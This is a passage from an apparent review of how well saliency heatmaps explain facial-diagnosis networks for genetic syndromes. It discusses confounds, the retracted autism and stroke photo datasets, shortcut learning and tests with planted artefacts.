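The correlation runs across photographs within one region. It tests whether faces with more eye signs have hotter eyes than other faces. A ranking compares the eyes with the nose and mouth of the same face. In this invented example, the correlation is a perfect 1 for both regions:

| Patient | Eye signs | Heat on eyes | Mouth signs | Heat on mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
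| A | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| D | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.9 |

Every patient has more signs at the eyes, and every map ranks the mouth first.

To test the order, researchers would rank the regions of each face by number of clinical signs and by Grad-CAM heat, then count how often the same region came first in both. They would have to compare the result with a fixed guess, such as always naming the mouth, and adjust for the number of possible signs in each region, because a face can have up to 15 eye signs but only 5 nose signs.

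Differences between syndromes could produce the correlation even if the maps did not follow the signs of individual patients. Most people with Williams syndrome had several mouth signs, including a wide mouth and a thick lower lip. For 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, the clinicians marked only one kind of mouth sign, a long groove between the nose and the upper lip. If a method produced the same map for every patient with a given diagnosis, with high saliency at the mouth for Williams and low saliency there for 22q11.2 deletion, its maps would correlate with the signs across the whole set.

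Differences between syndromes can produce a large correlation on their own. Suppose half the photographs show a syndrome with many mouth signs and high Grad-CAM heat at the mouth, and the other half show a syndrome with few mouth signs and low heat there. Within each half, signs and heat are unrelated. Because the split between the halves accounts for three quarters of the variance in the ranks, the rank correlation over all the photographs is still 0.75, well above Grad-CAM's 0.53.

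Smiling could have a similar effect. In a collection that largely overlaps with this one, Patel and colleagues counted smiles in 76% of the photographs of Angelman syndrome, 47% of Williams, 27% of 22q11.2 deletion and 15% of Noonan. A smile widens the mouth and shows the teeth, and several of the nine mouth signs, such as widely spaced teeth, are visible only when the lips are apart. Smiling patients may therefore have received more marks for the mouth. If the networks also responded to smiles, the mouth would have higher Grad-CAM values in the same photographs.

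Calculating the correlation separately for each syndrome would remove the differences between syndromes, but not the effect of smiles within a syndrome. With 34 photographs, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be distinguishable from zero. Averaging over the five syndromes would lower this threshold to about 0.16, so the existing data could show whether a correlation as large as 0.53 remains once the differences between syndromes are removed.

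The way the researchers built the collection may also favour agreement. Clinicians checked that each patient's appearance was consistent with the diagnosis, particularly when the source gave no genetic result. This removes wrong diagnoses but may also remove people who have the syndrome without its typical face. A network trained on the remaining photographs is more likely to rely on the typical signs. Similarly, clinicians who recognised a syndrome in a test photograph may have marked the signs they expected to find.

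### Why a count is not a weight

Counting signs gives them all equal weight, but geneticists consider some more informative than others. The Helmholtz Munich database lists the turned-out lower eyelid for 3 of its 7,739 disease entries, and all three are forms or names of Kabuki syndrome. It lists epicanthus, a fold of skin over the inner corner of the eye, for 371. Both are eye signs in the study, and each adds one point whenever a clinician marks it.

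GeneReviews treats the signs of Kabuki syndrome just as unequally. A patient's features count as typical only if they include long eye openings with the turned-out lid and at least two of four other signs: those of the eyebrows, nose and ears, and persistent fingertip pads. A patient can therefore have typical features without the nose sign.

A standard way to weight a sign is to compare how common it is in people with the syndrome and in people with the other possible diagnoses:

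w = log₂ [P(sign | syndrome) / P(sign | other diagnoses)].

In *Mutation spectrum of MLL2 in a cohort of kabuki syndrome patients*, 53 of 62 patients (85%) had turned-out lower eyelids, although doctors had selected the patients partly by this sign. If 1% of people with the other diagnoses had it, its weight would be log₂ 85, or 6.4. A sign that occurred in 60% of people with Kabuki syndrome and 30% of the others would have a weight of 1. If the signs occurred independently, more than six such signs would be needed to match the eyelid sign.

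Sümer and colleagues had some of the information needed to weight the signs. They tested statistically how well each sign separates the five syndromes, and the turned-out eyelid, down-slanting eye openings and a short columella were among the most useful. They used this test to help choose the three regions, but their correlation uses the unweighted count. The list also contains both general and specific terms, so one turned-out lid could be counted again as "abnormal eyelid morphology".

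Even a perfectly weighted list of clinical signs would describe what helps a doctor, but a network choosing among only 12 answers might reasonably weight the signs differently, or recognise Kabuki syndrome without using the eyelids.

### The missing eyes of Kabuki syndrome

Sümer and colleagues also compared patients with unaffected people. For each syndrome, region and saliency method, they tested whether the region scores of the two groups differed. The table gives the number of significant results among the 15 methods:

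| Syndrome | Eyes | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22q11.2 deletion | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Angelman | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Kabuki | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Noonan | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Williams | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Several of these results match the clinicians' marks. The signs of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome were mostly at the eyes and nose, and those of Angelman and Williams syndromes were prominent at the mouth. For Kabuki syndrome, the clinicians had seen eye signs in most of the photographs, but only 2 of the 15 tests were significant at the eyes.

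The researchers suggest that ordinary photographs may be too coarse to show some eye signs, such as squints and pale irises. This may explain the result for Angelman syndrome. It is less convincing for Kabuki syndrome, whose long eye openings and arched brows are fairly large. The eyes also gave 11 significant results for 22q11.2 deletion syndrome in photographs from the same collection.

Another explanation is that the eyes were hot in both groups. A network that uses the eyelids to recognise Kabuki syndrome may also use them to recognise an unaffected face. If the eyes had a mean rescaled heat of 0.7 in both groups, the test would find no difference, however much the network depended on them.

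A faithful map should give similar scores for patients and unaffected people when the network relies on a region equally in both groups. This undermines Sümer and colleagues' use of the comparison between groups as a measure of faithfulness, and their argument that explanations cannot be faithful if the scores are similar.

A difference between the groups also doesn't show that a map is faithful to the network. An edge detector doesn't use the network, yet it would mark more edges around the mouth in a group that smiled more, so its scores would differ significantly between the groups.

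The maps of the unaffected group also mix explanations of correct and incorrect predictions, because each map explains whichever prediction the network made. In cross-validation, the networks classified only 73% of unaffected people correctly, and the maps for the other 27% showed why the network had predicted a syndrome.

The number of significant results does not measure strength either, because all 15 methods used the same photographs and networks, and some are close variants of one another. The tests were also two-sided, so a region could count as different because it was cooler in patients.

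### Where clinicians look

Eye-tracking records where doctors actually look, rather than the signs they have learned to look for. In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 22 clinicians who worked in genetics and 22 non-clinicians as they viewed 16 photographs. Ten showed people who each had a different genetic condition, and six showed unaffected people. Participants viewed each photograph for seven seconds and answered whether the person had a genetic condition and, if so, which one. The clinicians correctly judged whether a condition was present 85.6% of the time, and the non-clinicians 76.9%.

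People look mainly at the eyes, nose and mouth of any face. To isolate what was specific to each photograph, the researchers subtracted each group's average gaze over all the photographs. They then averaged the gaze of the successful participants and kept only the places that received the most attention.

The model's maps came from occlusion, not Grad-CAM. The researchers covered parts of 448-pixel photographs with a 20-pixel square, measured the effect on the probability of the true condition, and averaged the maps of five networks. They left out one patient, with Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome, because the model had given the correct answer a probability of only 0.05%. This left nine affected faces, two of which the model had also misclassified, though less badly.

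They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), as in the tests on chest X-rays. Before comparing the model with the clinicians, they cut its map down to the same share of the face as the gaze map. Because they report these shares, the formula p / (2 − p) gives the IoU that random placement would produce:

| Share of the face kept | Expected by chance | Successful clinicians and the model | Successful clinicians and non-clinicians |
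|---|---|---|---|
| About 7% | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| About 3.5% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

An IoU of 0.15 is low, but it is about four times the level expected by chance. Two areas of equal size with an IoU of 0.15 share about 26% of their area, compared with the 7% expected from random placement. The regions highlighted for the model were therefore largely different from those the clinicians looked at, but the overlap is unlikely to be accidental.

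Random placement may be too easy a standard, since people's gaze and networks' saliency maps both concentrate on the eyes and mouth. Subtracting the average gaze partly corrects for this. A stricter baseline would pair the clinicians' gaze on one patient with the model's map of another. If these mismatched pairs also had an IoU near 0.15, the overlap would not depend on the particular patient.

The figure also depends on how the researchers trimmed the maps. In a preliminary version, *Human and computer attention in assessing genetic conditions*, Duong, Johny and colleagues (2023) did not match the areas, and the IoU was 0.11 at both cut-offs.

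Comparing 0.15 with 0.47 makes the model look worse than it should. The 0.47 comes from two averages of human gaze, recorded with the same device and processed the same way, over all 16 photographs. The 0.15 comes from comparing gaze with a quite different kind of measurement, over only nine of the photographs. Some of the gap would probably remain even if the model and the clinicians relied on the same signs. For instance, occlusion with a small square cannot hide the distance between the eyes, but a clinician judging that distance would look at the eyes.

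The clinicians and the model also had different tasks. A clinician counted as successful after recognising that the person had some condition, even without naming it. For Williams syndrome, 17 of the 22 clinicians did so but only 4 named the syndrome, and for 22q11.2 deletion syndrome the numbers were 21 and 3. The model's map showed which regions supported the specific diagnosis. The comparison is fairer for Down syndrome, which 18 clinicians named, but it rests on a single photograph.

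Gaze is an uncertain guide to clinicians' reasoning. Duong and colleagues point out that an expert may notice the decisive sign at once and spend the rest of the time searching for subtler ones. The eye-tracker would then record the most attention where the expert was least sure. If clinicians always check the eyes first, subtracting their average gaze also reduces the weight of the eyes in every map.

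Clinicians who answered correctly had gaze patterns more like those of successful non-clinicians than those of clinicians who answered wrongly. This could mean that looking at certain places helps people recognise a condition. It could also be noise, because for most patients only a few clinicians were wrong. Only one was wrong about the person with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, so the average gaze of unsuccessful clinicians for that patient came from a single person.

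Duong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other conditions, models or saliency methods. In the comparison with HPO terms, the correlation for the eyes was 0.44 with Grad-CAM but 0.11 with occlusion, so repeating the IoU measurement with Grad-CAM could give a noticeably different value.

### When the map and the clinicians disagree

A map may highlight a place where clinicians see nothing, even when tests on altered photographs have shown the map to be faithful. In that case, the network may have learned an artefact or found a real sign that clinicians overlook.

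For a well-studied syndrome, an artefact is usually the better guess. Geneticists have examined people with Down syndrome for generations, so they are unlikely to have missed a large visible sign. A network, however, can use any difference between the groups of photographs, and groups collected from websites and journals differ in many ways besides the diagnosis. Duong and colleagues cite a model that recognised COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately while relying heavily on clues outside the lungs.

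An overlooked sign is more likely when the syndrome is new or the difference is subtle. Doctors record what they can see and name, but a network can respond to a slight change in proportion that no one would notice in a single patient, or to a combination of changes that are all within the normal range. The HPO catalogue is also incomplete. Gargano and colleagues report that it gained 2,239 terms in the three years after October 2020, including 82 for the head or neck and 28 for the eye. A sign's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the sign does not exist.

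Agreement with clinical signs does not rule out an artefact either. If a network recognised Angelman syndrome only by smiles, Grad-CAM would highlight the mouth. This would match the HPO, which lists a wide mouth and a protruding tongue among the signs of the syndrome. A researcher who investigated only disagreements would never check this result.

### Confirming a new sign

A heatmap can suggest where to look for a clinical sign, but the sign must be defined precisely enough for other people to apply it. If a heatmap highlights the area below the nose, for example, researchers could measure the distance from the nose to the upper lip, divide it by the height of the face, and test whether this ratio differs in patients. They should fix the definition before they examine the patients in that test.

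They then need new patients and new controls. The controls should match the patients in age, sex and ancestry, and the same camera should photograph everyone in the same way. Some controls should have other syndromes, because a feature that differs only from healthy faces may be common to many conditions. Chen and colleagues provide a tool for the measuring. FaceKit calculates 120 features from a frontal photograph and expresses each as a z-score:

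z = (patient's value − reference mean) / reference standard deviation.

If the distance below the nose averages 15 millimetres in the reference group, with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, a patient whose distance is 18 millimetres has a z-score of 1.5. Chen and colleagues tried the tool on 50 groups of people with rare diseases, and in their case studies it captured features that doctors already knew. This agreement is a useful check on the tool, but it does not establish a new sign.

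Detecting small differences requires many patients. A study needs about 64 patients and 64 controls to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% level, and recruiting that many patients is difficult for a rare disease. Testing many features also produces more false positives. *Utility of 3D facial analysis as a biomarker in rare diseases exploration* (2026) tests 108 variables in hereditary angioedema, a condition that causes attacks of swelling. If the disease had no effect on the face, about five variables would still appear significant at the 5% level. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and any feature they find would need to be confirmed in a second group of patients.

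Other researchers could copy the design of the angioedema study, in which the team photographed participants when they were well and, where possible, again during attacks. Comparing a person with themselves removes differences in ancestry, bone structure and habitual expression. This works only for signs that come and go, so it would suit the blue tint that Wang and colleagues reported in stroke better than the shape of an eyelid.

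The people who place the landmarks or judge the feature should be blinded to the diagnosis so that their expectations don't bias the measurement. Researchers can also have clinicians diagnose new patients with and without instruction in the proposed sign. If their accuracy doesn't improve with instruction, the sign may be real but add nothing to the signs they already use.

A biological reason for heat on a facial region also helps, but only if it predicts something beyond the original observation. People can think of a reason for almost any part of the face, as the maps for Parkinson's disease showed. But if a gene shapes the upper lip, people with variants in closely related genes should have similar lips, and researchers can check this.

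Some recent studies of whole faces follow this logic. *AI-Based Facial Phenotyping Supports a Shared Molecular Axis* (2025) examined 14 people with the same variant in the gene PACS1. The diagnostic program, which had not been trained on their photographs, ranked the correct syndrome first for 6 of them and in the top ten for 13, out of more than 350 syndromes. The study then uses facial similarity as support for a shared molecular mechanism behind the syndromes linked to PACS1 and two other genes.

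*Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. The researchers measured the facial likeness between 11 people with variants in both copies of RNU4-2 and 90 people with ReNU syndrome, which results from other variants of the same gene. They trained the network without anyone who had ReNU syndrome, and used 100 people with 100 different disorders as a comparison group. The shared gene provides a reason for the likeness, but a likeness between whole faces does not identify a region or a sign.

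*Quantitative facial phenotyping and age-associated differences in Sickle cell disease* (2026) compares patients with controls of the same age and sex on 13 distances and angles between hand-marked points. Another group could repeat these measurements of named features in its own patients to see whether the differences recur. None of these studies was designed to confirm a region that a saliency map had ranked first. That would require defining a feature within the region and measuring it in people whose photographs the network had never received.

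## Telling signs of disease from artefacts of the photographs

A network that learns to separate patients from healthy people will use any difference between their photographs that helps. When the two sets of photographs come from different sources, some of those differences are artefacts. Many artefacts lie on the face, where highlighting on a Grad-CAM map looks reasonable. In autism research, many papers built on such photographs before anyone checked where they came from.

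### The autism photographs

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, uploaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces to Kaggle, a site where people share data for machine learning. He had labelled half the children autistic and half not autistic. *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, published in The Transmitter in December 2025, reported that he had downloaded photographs from websites about autism. The collection came without clinical records. Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that nobody can confirm whether any of the children has autism without first identifying the child.

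*Autism Disease Detection Using Transfer Learning Techniques* (2023), which used 2,936 of the photographs, reports that the contributor could not get pictures from clinics or other verified sources, that the original collection included incorrect images of autism, and that 89% of the children were white. In *Hugging Rain Man* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues warned that the collection had no expert diagnoses and that its pictures came from keyword searches.

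Researchers kept using the Kaggle collection, partly because they had few alternatives. Ji and colleagues knew of only one other open collection of autistic children's faces, and it contained measurements instead of pictures. *Artificial Intelligence in Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis*, a review, cites 14 studies that took their photographs from Kaggle and two that got them elsewhere. It says the Kaggle photographs allow "a robust analysis of the distinct facial markers associated with autism". The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the collection.

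Kaggle removed the original collection in 2022 for violating its terms of service, but Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other users uploaded copies. Springer Nature found the collection while investigating two papers, one of which had drawn attention for odd phrases that suggested machine-generated text. The publisher began retracting papers in November 2025 and identified 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters. It decided to remove the text of all but one because the photographs showed children whose families had probably never agreed to this use.

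Other publishers have responded unevenly. According to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026), the engineering institute IEEE attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, and Elsevier and PLOS retracted some of theirs. Wiley had already retracted two of its three articles in 2023, after an unrelated investigation. In January, JMIR Publications issued an *Expression of Concern* (2026) about another paper. In May, Frontiers issued a *Retraction* (2026) of a paper on classifying autistic children's faces because the images had no confirmed diagnoses and no documented consent. Its authors disagreed with the decision. A paper on robot-assisted therapy received a *Retraction* (2026) for the same reasons, which its authors accepted. As of March 2026, dozens of papers from other publishers still had no notice.

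Bishop and Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, told The Transmitter that facial features cannot be used to diagnose autism. Autism varies greatly from person to person, and clinicians diagnose it from behaviour. Alvares still thinks it is valid to ask whether autistic people's faces differ on average, because the face and the brain develop at about the same time before birth. Answering that question would require a large, tightly controlled set of photographs, taken with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis.

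### High accuracy on labels nobody can check

Papers based on such photographs often report high accuracy. In June 2026, a month after the two Frontiers retractions, another Frontiers journal published *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test accuracy of 96.2%. Its photographs came from an autism collection on Kaggle with 2,936 images, half of them labelled autistic. Piosenka's collection has the same number of images and the same even split, so the Kaggle collection is very probably the same one or a copy. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no ages, ethnicities, cameras or lighting conditions.

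High accuracy is not evidence that the labels are correct, because the test photographs have the same kind of labels as the training photographs. It may even be a sign that the network has learned something other than autism. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to how the pictures look. A perfect detector of autism would then agree with the labels only 90% of the time. A network that agreed with 96% of them would have to be responding to something else correlated with the labels, such as the type of website a picture came from.

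Bishop also pointed out that the children in the photographs face different ways, in different light and with different expressions, which would make any real facial differences harder to detect. If clinicians cannot diagnose autism from a face, a network that seems to do so from snapshots is probably detecting a difference between the sources of the photographs.

A heatmap would not necessarily show whether a network had used a sign of disease or an artefact of the photographs. *Diagnosis of Autism in Children using Facial Analysis and Deep Learning* (2020), which used a face collection from Kaggle, cites research that found a broad upper face and wide-set eyes in autistic children. Pictures chosen for a website about autism might more often show a child looking away from the camera, and a network that used this would produce heat on the eyes, just as one that used their spacing would. A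 reader who knew of the research would accept either map as confirmation.

Xin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UniAR*, make a similar claim about UniAR, a newer system that combines features of a picture with written descriptions of it generated by GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model. They report that its Grad-CAM maps concentrate on "clinically relevant facial areas", meaning around the eyes and mouth, and that less heat falls on the background than with an older method. They do not say which of their face collections the mapped pictures came from.

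One of those collections contains 12,381 still images "from Kaggle and Zenodo", another site for sharing research data. Xin and colleagues name neither the uploaders nor the original source, so the link to the retracted work is unproven. It is possible because *ASD Detection from Facial Images* (2025), a Zenodo upload, contains a copy of Piosenka's photographs. But the UniAR collection is about four times as large as Piosenka's, so most of it must be other material or altered copies of the same pictures.

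The accuracy figures are suspicious whichever photographs these are:

| Method | Kaggle and Zenodo images | Hugging Rain Man videos |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 98.7% | 84.5% |
| Six comparison methods | 94.5–98.2% | 78.4–82.6% |

Ji and colleagues recorded the Hugging Rain Man videos with caregivers' consent at a special education school and a regular kindergarten. Every method did much better on the pictures gathered online than on these videos. Subtle changes of expression may be harder to classify, but pictures from mixed sources also contain more artefacts that a model can learn from. Duplicates could also have improved the results on the online pictures. Xin and colleagues used 70% of the images for training and the rest for testing, and don't describe checking for copies of the same picture in both sets.

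The videos also contain artefacts. Boys made up 80% of the autistic children and 56% of the others. If the autistic children were mostly filmed at the special school and the others at the kindergarten, the rooms and lighting would also differ between the groups.

UniAR's heatmaps are also incomplete because some information about the face reaches the network as text, and Grad-CAM on the image layers cannot show which part of the face GPT-4o used to write that text. The July 2026 audit of vision-language models suggests checking such systems by removing the image and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers could test UniAR with the text and a blank image, then with the image and no text.

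A collection of "stroke" faces on Kaggle had even worse labels. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reported that the collection's 1,024 pictures included duplicates, infants, film stars and many people with Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the facial nerve. *Scientific Reports* had published a paper on a stroke detector trained on these pictures. The journal retracted the paper in June 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

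A network trained on these pictures could detect "stroke" from a drooping mouth, but it would have learned to recognise Bell's palsy, which usually paralyses the forehead as well, while a stroke usually spares it. Its heatmap would look right to a neurologist and might even be perfectly faithful, yet the network might miss the patients who need emergency treatment.

### Many causes of heat in one place

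Because a Grad-CAM map adds up the channels in each cell, it does not record which channel supplied the heat. In an invented example, two networks look at the same eye:

| Channel | Contribution in network A | Contribution in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the eyelid | 4 | 0 |
| Reflection of a flash in the eye | 0 | 4 |
| Value on the map | 4 | 4 |

Network A uses a possible sign of disease and network B uses an artefact, but their maps are the same. A finer grid might separate a reflection on the pupil from the edge of the eyelid, but it could not separate the eyelid's shape from make-up on it.

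Heat over the eyes therefore has many possible explanations, and each needs its own test:

| Possible cause | How it could become linked to the diagnosis | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Eyelid shape | The disease changes it | Measure it in new patients and matched controls |
| Direction of gaze | Patients look at a doctor or parent, controls at the camera | Give everyone the same target to look at |
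| Flash | The clinic uses one and the controls' photographer does not | Use the same camera and lighting for both groups |
| Age | Patients are older and have more wrinkles | Match the groups by age |
| Ancestry | Patients and controls come from different populations | Match the groups by ancestry |
| Make-up | More patients are women, or patients come to the clinic without it | Match by sex and remove make-up before the photograph |

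Averted gaze in a photograph can be a sign of a medical condition or an artefact of how the picture was taken. Clinicians consider unusual eye contact when they diagnose autism, so averted eyes could have a medical cause, but the child may also have been looking at a parent standing beside the photographer. Only a procedure that treats every child alike can separate these possibilities, and even then a single photograph is weak evidence about behaviour.

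Editing pictures, for example by thickening the eyeliner, can show which feature a network responds to. How researchers chose and photographed their subjects determines whether they can attribute that feature to the disease.

### When a map exposes a shortcut

Saliency maps have sometimes helped show that a network was using artefacts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to recognise the disease on chest X-rays, often taking the positive and negative X-rays from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that the networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the sources they had trained on, but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

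The maps helped explain the drop. They highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the X-rays and the letters that technicians place on them to mark left and right. These letters differ in style and position between hospitals, so they can reveal where an X-ray came from. DeGrave and colleagues also used a generative network to edit the X-rays, so their conclusion did not depend on heatmaps alone.

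Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in medical and other images, including a text tag, a stripe and a blurred background, and trained networks that demonstrably relied on them. They then tested whether several kinds of explanation, including saliency maps, would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were mostly ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, like the blur. Some saliency maps also raised false alarms by highlighting an artefact when the network did not rely on it.

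These results are compatible. A letter in the corner of an X-ray is away from the lungs, and radiologists know that it cannot be a symptom. A blur, however, can affect the whole image. It may change the network's response everywhere, and the map will then highlight the areas where the network detects detail, which could well be where a doctor expects the disease.

A saliency map of a face photograph has a good chance of showing that a model relies on a curtain, a name badge or a strip of hospital wall. It might also reveal reliance on a feeding tube taped to the cheek, if the reader notices the tube and knows that only patients have one. It is unlikely to reveal reliance on warmer light, a different lens or a difference in age, because these alter the same eyes and skin that show signs of disease. Tight cropping removes artefacts in the background but leaves those on the face, which are the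 hardest to detect with a map.

Newer methods depend less on a human reader. OSCAR, the 2025 method that compares the block rankings of several networks, can detect reliance on sex without anyone judging whether a heatmap looks odd. A researcher still has to suspect that the network relies on sex, have sex recorded for each image, and find balanced data to train the comparison network. OSCAR may also work less well on aligned faces because it compares positions. If a disease and sex both affect the eyebrows, the disease network's ranking could resemble the sex network's even when the two respond to different features there.

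### Checking the labels and the controls

The easiest check, done before any training, is whether researchers can state who made each diagnosis and by what method, where and when each photograph was taken, and whether the person in it agreed to its use. If they cannot, the project should stop, because no later test can correct the labels.

A dataset's popularity is no substitute for this information. Retraction Watch reports that an author whose stroke data were questioned responded by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician who investigated the Kaggle collections, describes "a kind of laundering effect" when reviews cite such papers, because few readers go back to the source.

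A few minutes spent checking the photographs can reveal a lot. Barnett used a reverse image search to trace four of the stroke photographs to an article in a Canadian dental journal. The same method can find duplicates, which could otherwise end up in both the training and test sets. In *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, Dominy describes a more formal proposal that journals accept only data from a register that an independent body has validated.

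Besides sound labels, a dataset needs controls who resemble the patients in everything except the disease. Careful recording does not guarantee this. *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images*, a clinic-based study, used pictures of 92 children, recorded with one model of phone and with parents' consent. The average ages of the two groups were similar, but 35 of the 43 autistic children were boys, compared with 27 of the 49 controls. A network that recognised only sex, and classified every boy as autistic and every girl as not autistic, would be right for 57 of the 92 children, or 62%, compared with 53% for always choosing the larger group.

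Dingemans, Hinne and colleagues (2023), in *PhenoScore*, used much stricter controls. PhenoScore distinguishes genetic syndromes by combining a facial photograph with a list of the person's other clinical features. For each person with a syndrome, they chose a control of the same sex, similar age and the same ethnicity from a database of 1,200 people, and all the controls had neurodevelopmental disorders too. This makes it harder for the program to succeed by recognising age, sex, ancestry or a feature that many such disorders share.

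Under these conditions, faces alone were not very informative for most of the 40 syndromes. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.58, barely better than guessing. The median Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer, was 0.24. A program that gave everyone a probability of 50% would score 0.25. Adding the other clinical features raised the median area under the curve to 0.91.

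Some syndromes had only a few patients, and telling one disorder from others is harder than telling it from good health. Even so, it is striking that networks trained on unverified photographs appear to recognise autism, which has no diagnostic facial features, far better than PhenoScore recognises most genetic syndromes from matched photographs.

Some facial differences remained after matching. For Koolen-de Vries syndrome, a genetic condition with a known facial appearance, predictions from the face alone had an area under the curve of 0.91 in 63 patients and their controls. The heatmaps highlighted the nose and eyes, as the medical literature suggests. These heatmaps came from LIME, a method that alters parts of the input at random and records how the prediction changes, so they are not evidence about Grad-CAM. But heat on the eyes is more informative here than in the autism studies, because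 matching makes a difference in age, sex or broad ethnic group an unlikely explanation.

The maps still contain noise. Dingemans and colleagues averaged the five patients with the highest scores for each syndrome, and found areas where patients looked more like controls than like one another. They attribute this to random variation between faces. Five patients are too few to average out such variation, and choosing the highest scores favours the patients who fit the model best.

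Matching also works only for the characteristics that researchers record. If the patients' photographs came from many clinics and the controls' from one, matching by age, sex and ethnicity would not remove the difference in cameras.

### Testing the background and planting an artefact

Researchers can test whether the area around the face predicts the diagnosis by covering every face with an oval of the same size and training a new network on what remains. If that area doesn't predict the diagnosis, the network should do no better than guessing. With 200 test photographs, half of them of patients, guessing will give an accuracy between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. An accuracy of 75% would mean that the background, hair or clothing predicts the label.

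This does not prove that the original network uses the background. To test that, researchers can swap the backgrounds of patients' and controls' photographs and check whether the network's predictions match the face or the background. The low-muscle-mass study, where 61% of the heat lay outside the face, would be a good candidate for both tests.

A related test removes fine detail from the images instead of removing the face. *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (2021) took 500 normal X-rays and 500 showing pneumonia from each of three collections and shrank them drastically. A network could still learn to tell the two classes apart. It may have relied partly on real signs of disease, since pneumonia can whiten a large part of a lung. Medical signs would be a much less likely explanation if a network could detect a disease whose signs are supposed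 to lie in the eyelids from pictures too small to show an eyelid.

If the background-only network fails, artefacts on the face itself remain possible. Here researchers can borrow the planted artefacts of Adebayo and colleagues and measure what their own maps would reveal:

1. Copy the training photographs and add an artefact to 90% of the patients and 10% of the controls.
2. Train a network on the altered copies.
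3. Test it on new photographs with the artefact in the same proportions, and again with the proportions reversed. With equal groups, a network that used only the artefact would be right 90% of the time in the first test and 10% in the second.
4. Give its heatmaps to people who do not know what the artefact is, mixed with maps from a network trained on unaltered photographs, and ask them which network has a problem.

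The last step measures false alarms as well as misses. The whole test should ideally be repeated with several artefacts, such as a coloured dot on the forehead, slightly redder eyelids and a faint blue tint over the whole picture. If people find the dot but miss the eyelids and the tint, the study's ordinary heatmaps are evidence against artefacts like the dot, but provide little evidence against the other kinds. In the FaceX tests, the region of a planted feature ranked first only half of the time, so expectations should be modest.

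People who easily detect a planted artefact may still miss a natural one, because researchers plant artefacts they can think of, and the difficult ones are those nobody has anticipated.

### New clinics, skin tones and ages

Testing the network on photographs from a new clinic can reveal artefacts that nobody has identified. The new set needs both patients and controls, photographed in the same way, because taking patients from one hospital and controls from another would introduce a new artefact. If accuracy falls sharply, the network may have been using something specific to the original clinic, as in the COVID-19 study. Accuracy may also have fallen because the new patients have milder disease, so researchers should compare severity before they blame an artefact.

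Researchers should also recompute the region ranking at the new clinic. If the accuracy holds but the eyes fall from first place to third, the network may be recognising the disease by different features at each clinic, and the original ranking should not count as a general fact about the disease. Stable results are encouraging, but two clinics can share an artefact. If both photograph patients in bed and controls standing, the network can use the angle of the head at both.

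For UniAR's outside test, Xin and colleagues collected autism-related videos from three social media platforms, and three clinical practitioners annotated them. This tests whether the system works on new platforms, but not whether its results match diagnoses that clinicians made by examining the children.

Overall accuracy can also hide a failure in a small group. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) tested an emotion-recognition network on faces from a large collection gathered online. Only 52 of the 2,864 test faces (1.8%) belonged to the group with the darkest skin. At the network's overall accuracy of about 40%, the margin of error for 52 faces is roughly 13 percentage points in either direction, so the network could perform considerably worse for this group without the test clearly showing it.

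Even dividing people by skin tone is difficult, because a photograph records the light as well as the skin. A common measure is the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b),

where L is lightness from 0 to 100 and b is the balance between blue and yellow. Cabanas and colleagues counted angles below 30° as dark and angles from 30° to 55° as medium. Take a person with a lightness of 45 and a b of 18, which gives an angle of about −16°. If brighter light raises the measured lightness to 62 and leaves b unchanged, the angle becomes 34°, and the same person moves from the dark group to the medium one.

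The results depended on the skin-tone measure. For the same network, 83% of "surprised" labels on dark-skinned faces were correct when faces were grouped by ITA, but only 12% were correct when the measure also used hue. Neither figure is reliable, because there were so few faces per emotion. Cabanas and colleagues also found different Grad-CAM patterns for different skin tones, though they looked only at selected examples.

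For a disease, the ranking may differ between skin tones because redness is harder to see on dark skin, so a network might reasonably rely more on texture there. The network could also have learned its signs from light-skinned patients and rely on artefacts for everyone else. Accuracy within each group, with its margin of error, helps to distinguish these cases. If a group is too small for a useful estimate, the ranking should not be applied to it.

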